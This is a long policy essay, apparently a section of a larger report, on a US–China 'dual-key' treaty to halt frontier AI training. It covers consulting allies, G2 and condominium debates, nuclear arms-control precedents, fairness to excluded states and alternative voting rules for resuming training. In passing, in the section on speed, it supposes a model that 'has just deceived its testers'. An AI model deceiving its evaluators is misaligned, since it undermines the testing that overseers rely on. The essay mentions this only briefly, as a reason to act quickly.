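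The United States sometimes failed to consult its allies during nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. In July 1982, the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Both governments rejected it, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, later complained that nobody had consulted him. In 1986, President Reagan discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik. Britain's nuclear force depended on American missiles, so Margaret Thatcher flew to Washington the following month to get reassurance.

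The final treaty of 1987 nevertheless protected several of the allies' interests. The Soviet Union had wanted to count British and French nuclear weapons, and the United States refused. West Germany decided for itself to give up 72 older missiles that were blocking a deal. The five host countries also signed a separate agreement that allowed Soviet inspectors onto bases on their territory, because Washington could not consent on their behalf.

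The allies had influence partly because the missiles had to be based on their territory. The Netherlands put off its decision to accept them until 1985. In an AI halt, the Netherlands and South Korea would have similar leverage through their factories, while Canada or Belgium would have to rely on Washington's goodwill.

The United States could promise to consult its allies before using its key, and to make no concession about another country's companies or territory without that country's consent. France could have its own inspector alongside the American and Chinese ones, and the right to attend Council sessions about French laboratories. These changes would keep the two-key system in place but slow American decisions. If the United States in practice waited for every ally to agree, China would be negotiating with dozens of governments instead of one. China might also reasonably want the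 same arrangements for its own partners.

### Would nearly all states join?

Scher and colleagues claim that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract "nearly all other states". This is plausible for most countries. A state with no large AI cluster would give up little by joining and would keep its access to chips. If it refused, it might lose even its supply of phones. And if the two largest economies both told it to join, it would have no comparable economy to turn to instead.

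In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for frontier AI to be controlled through mandatory testing, incident reports and possibly a UN body to verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among them. But 20 countries are only about a tenth of the UN's members, and none of these measures would ban large training runs or give Washington and Beijing a veto.

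The two powers' coalitions also overlap very little. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, while the American supply-chain coalition had 24 members by the summer. AI Central reports that only Kazakhstan had joined both, although nothing formally stops a country from doing so. Countries might choose differently if Washington and Beijing asked for the same thing, since none would then have to pick a side.

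The number of states that join a halt is a poor measure of its success. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The countries that most wanted the bomb stayed out or withdrew. A halt meant to prevent any superintelligence from being built could fail even if 98% of states joined.

If ten other states could realistically reach the frontier within a decade, and each independently had a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all ten joined would be only about 35%. The true figure might be higher, because each state would find joining easier once others had joined. It might be lower if Russia, which has nuclear weapons and a UN veto, demanded major concessions for joining.

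Capable states would want not only permission to buy chips but also a guaranteed minimum supply of computing that neither key-holder could withhold during an unrelated dispute. The June suspension showed that access to AI can disappear overnight. Some countries might also ask for a stake in the shared research infrastructure that Scher and colleagues imagine, or for chips held under inspection in their own data centres.

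Other countries might want security guarantees as well. During the halt, the United States and China would still have the most powerful models, and a country that had given up the chance to catch up would want protection against the misuse of those models. Similarly, West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them.

But guarantees can fail. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States when Washington forced it to abandon its nuclear work. The Carter administration was negotiating with Beijing at the same time, and it ended the treaty when it recognised the People's Republic.

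## Would this be rule by two great powers, and would that be wrong?

A dual-key rule would leave the decision to resume frontier training to the United States and China, but a country that can't rely on security guarantees will want a say in it too. Critics would call this a condominium, meaning joint rule by two powers over matters that also concern others.

In law, "condominium" means joint rule by two or more states, as when Britain and France governed the New Hebrides, the Pacific islands that are now Vanuatu, from 1906 to 1980. Each power had its own police and schools. The islanders were citizens of neither country, and they first elected an assembly by universal suffrage in 1975.

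A dual-key rule would leave France or Brazil far more independent than that. It would be closer to what the international relations theorist Hedley Bull called great-power management in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull argued that great powers provide some order in a world without a government. They do this partly by managing their relations with each other, for example by controlling crises and preserving a balance of power. They also use their strength to direct other states' affairs, either each in its own region or together in a concert or condominium.

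Under a dual-key rule, the United States and China would manage their own rivalry and also direct the affairs of other countries. Few other countries would object if the two promised not to train frontier AI without each other's consent. But the rule would also let their inspectors refuse a French company's training run.

Bull argued that a great power needs both strength and recognition from other states that it has special rights and duties. In his view, great powers can manage international order only if enough states accept them in that role. He thought they could not safely spell out their privileges in full, because most states believe all states are equal. A dual-key treaty would do the opposite, naming two countries and writing their privileges into law. The UN Charter did the same for five countries in 1945 and is still in force, though resentment of the veto persists.

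### The G2, from Bergsten to Trump

C. Fred Bergsten, an American economist, proposed a US–China "Group of Two" in 2005. He expected the two countries to become the only economic superpowers and thought the world would make little progress on economic problems unless the two talked to each other. Tang (2025), in *Trump's seemingly offhand reference to a 'G2' hands status to China*, quotes him as saying he never meant the G2 to replace the G7 or G20, or to dictate to other countries.

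In January 2009, Zbigniew Brzezinski, a former US national security adviser, extended the idea beyond economics. According to The Irish Times' *Familiar tests for new world order*, his G2 would deal with the financial crisis, climate change, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and perhaps the Middle East peace process.

China's premier, Wen Jiabao, rejected the idea that May, after a summit with the European Union in Prague. China Daily's *Wen rejects allegation of China, US monopolizing world affairs in future* (2009) quotes him calling the view that China and the United States would manage world affairs alone "baseless and wrong". He added that China was still a developing country. Wen had practical reasons to refuse, since he was trying to reassure the Europeans and China would have had to help pay for any joint leadership.

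The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Obama in Asia* suggested that other countries' talk of a G2 partly reflected anxiety about their own weakness. But it also found that China and the United States sensed this weakness and used it to their advantage.

American officials later dropped the term. Mira Rapp-Hooper, who worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, told Tang that it "plays very poorly" in Japan, Australia and India, where people take it to mean that Washington is deferring to China.

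Trump revived the term "G2" on 30 October 2025, when he posted "The G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" moments before meeting Xi in South Korea. He used it again during his visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Mint's *China's Former US Envoy Says Beijing Rejects Trump's 'G-2' Tag* (2026).

Trump didn't say the two countries should govern anyone else, and Bergsten thought he just meant the two biggest economies getting together. A nationalist Chinese blog saw more in the remark and concluded that Europe no longer mattered, "let alone Japan or India". After the September summit in Washington, Sharma (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *US-China Ties*, an Indian newspaper column, but was much less pleased about it, arguing that only China matters to America now because nobody else can truly hurt it.

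### What Beijing says now

Chinese officials still reject the "G2" label. In March 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China does not accept "the logic that the world can be run by major countries", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Wang Yi* (2026). The summary doesn't mention the G2, but Caixin's *China's Top Diplomat Rejects 'G2' World Order Ahead of Trump's Planned Visit* (2026) treated the remark as a rejection of it. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told reporters in May that one or two countries could not and should not run the world.

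In the same speech, Wang said that major countries should "shoulder more responsibilities". In October he went further, saying that China and the United States have the capability and the responsibility to govern AI and should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (People's Daily, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). This is close to Bull's idea of a great power. Beijing objects to two countries ruling, but not to the idea that they have special duties. It also has a veto in the UN Security Council and shows no sign of wanting to give it up. Its dislike of the term "G2" is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a second key.

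Some Chinese scholars openly support a G2. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, argued in July that an "institutionalised" G2 could help guarantee world peace (Wang, 2026, *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*). The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* records the same disagreement over AI. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argued that only China and the United States can drive the world toward an effective framework. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against a closed club of technological powers and wanted the Global South included.

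Officially, Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. China Daily (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to work through the UN on major questions about how AI will be governed.

China has also built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (Waico), which launched with no members from the G7 or the EU, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out. The day after the launch, in July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo, according to *From solo to symphony* (2026), published on a Chinese state website. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join the organisation, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

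These bodies would give China very different amounts of power over a halt. In the UN General Assembly, China would have one of 193 votes. In the Security Council, it would have a veto, but so would Russia, France and Britain. In an organisation it founded and hosts in Shanghai, China would probably have more influence than any other member. Beijing has not said which body, if any, should decide whether forbidden training may resume.

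### Should the people at risk have a say?

The United States and China together have about 1.75 billion people, roughly a fifth of the world's population. If their governments wrongly resumed training and the resulting system killed everyone, nearly four-fifths of the dead would have lived in countries without a key.

The idea that this is unfair reflects what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it. Taken literally, the principle is unworkable, because it would give almost everyone in the world a say in American interest rates. But it is much more persuasive when a decision could kill people who would never have agreed to it.

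Giving every government a veto would not solve the problem, because any one of them could keep training paused worldwide, and many represent their own people badly. Most people in the two key-holding countries couldn't vote out the government holding their key either, because China doesn't hold competitive national elections.

Defenders of the rule can also point out that a few companies can now impose the risk on everyone without asking other countries. Requiring two governments' consent would be a considerable improvement. This is a good reason to prefer a dual-key halt to no halt, but it doesn't show that the consent of two is enough.

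### Would two governments serve themselves?

The two key-holders might expect most of the profits from frontier AI but only part of the losses. Suppose safe resumption would be worth 100 to the world, with 60 going to the United States and China, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, with 2,100 falling on them in proportion to their population. The two governments would then gain from resuming if the chance of catastrophe were below about 2.8%, but the world as a whole would gain only if it were below about 1%.

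These numbers are invented, and the bias disappears if the two countries' share of the gains is no larger than their share of the losses. Still, the example shows that while a second key lets China stop the United States from being reckless alone, neither country would stop the other if both stood to gain from the same gamble.

#### China and the 1963 test ban

China itself made this accusation in 1963, against a treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Chinese government denounced the treaty as a fraud a few days before it was signed on 5 August. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which the nuclear powers could already carry out, and Beijing argued that they wanted to keep their own weapons while preventing China from building any. China called for a conference of all countries to abolish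 nuclear weapons.

China was partly right. President Kennedy had told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The treaty also gave each of the three original parties a veto over amendments. In 1991, other members tried to extend the ban to underground tests but failed because the United States and Britain opposed the change.

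But the test ban also helped people who had no part in the negotiations. The three powers stopped spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and more than 100 countries eventually joined them. China did not join. It tested its first bomb above ground in 1964 and continued atmospheric tests until 1980, exposing other countries to fallout without their consent.

A rule can serve the governments that wrote it and still be good for everyone else. With an AI rule, the main concern is what it leaves out. The United States and China might restrict the training runs that other countries could afford while approving exceptions for each other, much as the nuclear powers banned the tests they could do without.

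### Would a temporary privilege become permanent?

Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power, or with particular leverage over AI development, may join the Executive Council. But their draft does not require the United States and China to admit anyone, and neither country would be keen to share its power.

#### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

India objected to a similar inequality in the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it bars every other member from having nuclear weapons.

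India wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to balance obligations, with the nuclear powers reducing their arsenals while other countries agreed not to build any. On disarmament, the final text includes only a promise to negotiate in good faith, with no deadline, and India refused to sign. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several more in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, accused the nuclear powers of practising "nuclear apartheid".

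The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally meant to last 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. That gave the countries without nuclear weapons some leverage, because they could threaten to let it lapse or renew it only for a short period. In 1995, they agreed to extend it indefinitely. More than thirty years later, all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. The world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but mainly because Washington and Moscow reduced their own.

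India might have wanted its own bomb even under a fairer treaty, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The unequal treaty also seems to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

#### They can block it anyway

The usual defence of such privileges is that they only recognise power these states already have. Leaving the United States or the Soviet Union out of a treaty would not have disarmed either country. Likewise, no halt could work if the United States or China rejected it, so a treaty might as well give both a veto.

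The United States and China can each refuse to join a halt, or wreck one by training in defiance of it. This is a reason to require both governments' consent, but it doesn't justify making their consent sufficient, as a dual-key rule does. A rule that also required some other group's approval would take the same facts into account, since each of the two governments could still block any decision it found intolerable.

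### Can two governments speak for the rest?

On 22 June 1973, President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. They promised to consult each other urgently whenever their relations with each other or with another country seemed to risk nuclear conflict.

The Soviet Union originally proposed that the two superpowers renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Western Europe relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion, so this would have removed much of its protection. Henry Kissinger, the American negotiator, weakened the text considerably. A British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, secretly drafted much of it for him, and the final version preserved both superpowers' obligations to their allies. Most of the other allies learned of the agreement late, and French leaders feared it was the beginning of joint rule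 by the two superpowers.

The superpowers were soon at odds again. During the Arab–Israeli war that October, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert without consulting its NATO allies. Michel Jobert, the French foreign minister, complained that the superpowers had treated Europe as a "non-person". His complaint was fair, but the problem was that Washington had excluded its allies from an agreement with Moscow and then from a confrontation with it, not that the two powers ruled jointly.

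Brimelow's role shows that a great power can let other countries shape an agreement without making them parties to it. But Britain had that role only because Kissinger offered it, and France and West Germany got no similar offer. If Washington consulted Tokyo about resuming training, it could still ignore the answer. Perhaps neither power would consult India or Nigeria.

#### Are two governments faster?

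The practical case for excluding other countries is speed, an advantage that is real but easy to exaggerate. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan (2026), formerly President Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. He believes that superpowers have a responsibility to manage powerful technologies and have done so before, but his example suggests that talks between two rivals can be slow even when no other country is involved.

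Speed also matters more for some decisions than others. A week's delay in restoring a limit could be serious if a model has just deceived its testers, but a few more months before lifting a six-year halt would usually matter much less.

### Forbidding and resuming

The most serious argument for unequal authority is that it might prevent a catastrophe. If a farmer is about to burn a field during a drought, two neighbours would be justified in stopping him before asking the rest of the village, but that wouldn't give them the right to decide for the village when burning is safe.

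The same reasoning supports a power to forbid frontier training much better than a power to resume it. The United States and China protect people in other countries when they forbid a dangerous run, including people who were never consulted. Letting training resume exposes those people to a risk they might have refused. The argument for a ban doesn't settle what the two countries may do to a country that refuses to comply, least of all whether they may use force.

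There are three good objections to this distinction. The first is that forbidding can also do harm. If larger models would lead to medicines that saved a million lives a year, a halt that lasted ten years too long would result in ten million preventable deaths. Many of those deaths might be in poor countries, while the key-holders would lose less because they already had the best models. A power to forbid therefore needs limits too, such as a duty to show every few years that the danger remains.

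Resumption would return the world to normal, but the two governments could hardly use that to justify leaving other countries out of the decision. Before the halt, an American company needed no foreign country's consent to train a model, and the governments would have joined the halt because they thought that freedom endangered everyone. They could reasonably reply that they would never accept a halt that other countries could prolong. If so, it would be better to settle for a weaker rule than to insist on a fairer one that they wouldn't sign.

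Finally, resuming training could be an emergency measure. If a secret project were close to building a superintelligence, the members might want to train a defensive system at once. The argument from catastrophe would then support letting two governments resume training, but only for that defensive system and only while the emergency lasted.

These points favour a rule that allows restrictions to be tightened faster than they are relaxed. The United States and China could maintain or tighten a halt by themselves, but would need wider consent to let larger training runs resume.

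### Could the middle powers act without them?

Many other governments don't want to wait for an invitation to take part. Republic World's *With Trump in China for High-Stakes Xi Summit, Is the G2 Back* reports that American allies fear bilateral deals that ignore their interests. BRICS members and other developing countries worry that such deals would draw capital and technology away from them, according to the Slovenian article *G2 ali partnerstvo v senci rivalstva?* ("G2 or a partnership in the shadow of rivalry?").

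Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known appeal for an alternative at Davos in January 2026. He said that middle powers must act together because countries that are not at the table are "on the menu". On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the dominant states and the giant computing companies. The 22 leaders who called for mandatory testing of frontier AI that September also wanted rules that the United States and China had not written.

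Researchers have proposed two kinds of coalition led by middle powers. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that members agree not to build superintelligence and put increasing economic pressure on countries outside the agreement until even the United States and China join. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose many contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers pool their money, computers and researchers to develop advanced AI of their own.

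A coalition for stopping would have leverage if it included the chip-making countries, though cutting off new chips would take years to have much effect. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for their defence and might not want to threaten it.

A coalition to build frontier AI could give its members something to bargain with before a halt, but once the halt began, the agreement would forbid the largest models they might want to train. They might also find it harder to persuade others that frontier training is too dangerous to continue if they had just spent billions on joining the race.

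Middle powers are therefore unlikely to be able to impose a halt by themselves. They could have more influence over a halt that the United States and China wanted, because the two powers would need their cooperation. Middle powers could refuse to join unless they had a say in resuming training. They would have to hold out together, though, because any country that settled early could probably get better terms for itself.

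### What would a wider rule cost?

Negotiators could give other states seats on the Council, set an end date for the two powers' privilege, or create a third key. The table compares several voting rules for resumption. It uses the same illustrative error rates as before (20% for wrongful approvals and 30% for wrongful blocks) and assumes that errors are independent.

| Who must agree to resume | Added vetoes | Unsafe training goes ahead | Safe training stays blocked | Average reviews before safe training resumes |
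|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | None | 4% | 51% | 2.0 |
| Both, plus one independent body | One | 0.8% | 66% | 2.9 |
| All members of a five-state Council | Three | 0.03% | 83% | 5.9 |
| Both, plus at least five of nine other states | One, shared by the nine | 0.08% | 56% | 2.3 |

With annual reviews, a Council of five would take almost six years on average to approve training that was already safe. Shared evidence would narrow the differences between these rules in practice. The table also leaves out bargaining, and each new veto would let another government demand concessions in return for its consent.

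#### More seats on the Council

Enlarging the Council would be the simplest change to the MIRI draft, but the draft requires consensus, so each new member could block resumption alone. If India, France and Brazil joined, five countries would hold keys instead of two. Countries still excluded, such as Indonesia and Nigeria, would have the same basic complaint and might not find the arrangement much fairer.

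The Council could instead keep the American and Chinese vetoes and also require a majority of its other members. The fund that helps developing countries phase out ozone-destroying chemicals uses a related rule. When its executive committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed members and most of the developing ones. On the table's assumptions, requiring five of the nine votes would add only about three months to the average wait for safe training, because none of the nine could hold up the decision alone.

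The key-holders might try to buy those five votes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by about 59% when it takes a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Choosing members by lot shortly before each review would leave less time for such deals, but it might also give the members less time to study the evidence.

#### An end date for the privilege

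The two-power rule could expire after ten years while the halt itself continued. This would add no vetoes at first, so the United States and China could begin with the arrangement they found easiest to accept. The treaty would have to specify what would replace the rule, such as the two vetoes plus a majority of nine. If it only promised a conference on a replacement, the two powers could block any change.

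The UN Charter's review clause is a discouraging example. It put a proposal for a conference to review the Charter on the General Assembly's agenda after ten years. In 1955, the Assembly decided to hold the conference at an appropriate time, but it never has. Any amendment also needs the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

An end date could also lead Washington and Beijing to rush to raise the limit in the ninth year, while they could still do it alone. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the wider vote for any increase in the final two years, but the slower procedure would then start earlier.

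#### A third key

An independent scientific body would be the obvious candidate for a third key. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but only to assess evidence, not to make decisions. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States voted against them. If the United States objects to the panel even in an advisory role, it seems unlikely to let the panel hold a key.

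Independence also does not guarantee representation. In the New Hebrides, Britain and France had a Joint Court whose president was appointed by the King of Spain. This gave the two powers a neutral judge but did not represent the islanders. Scientists could similarly stop the key-holders from misreading the evidence, or pretending to, but would have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of a country such as Kenya. A group of other states holding a key would have more of that authority but probably less expertise.

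Both key-holders would keep their vetoes under any of these arrangements, so neither would have to trust its rival more than before. But they would lose the ability to lift the halt together over everyone else's objections. China would find it hard to oppose such an arrangement openly after years of calling for the United Nations to have the central role. Washington may be the larger obstacle, because Trump opposes global rules on AI.

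If neither the United States nor China would accept another veto, other states could ask for a power to delay. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but can't stop them. A majority of the halt's other members might have the right to postpone any resumption once, for six months, and to see the test results during that time. The two countries could still go ahead afterwards, but they would first have to defend their evidence to the governments whose people they were putting at risk.
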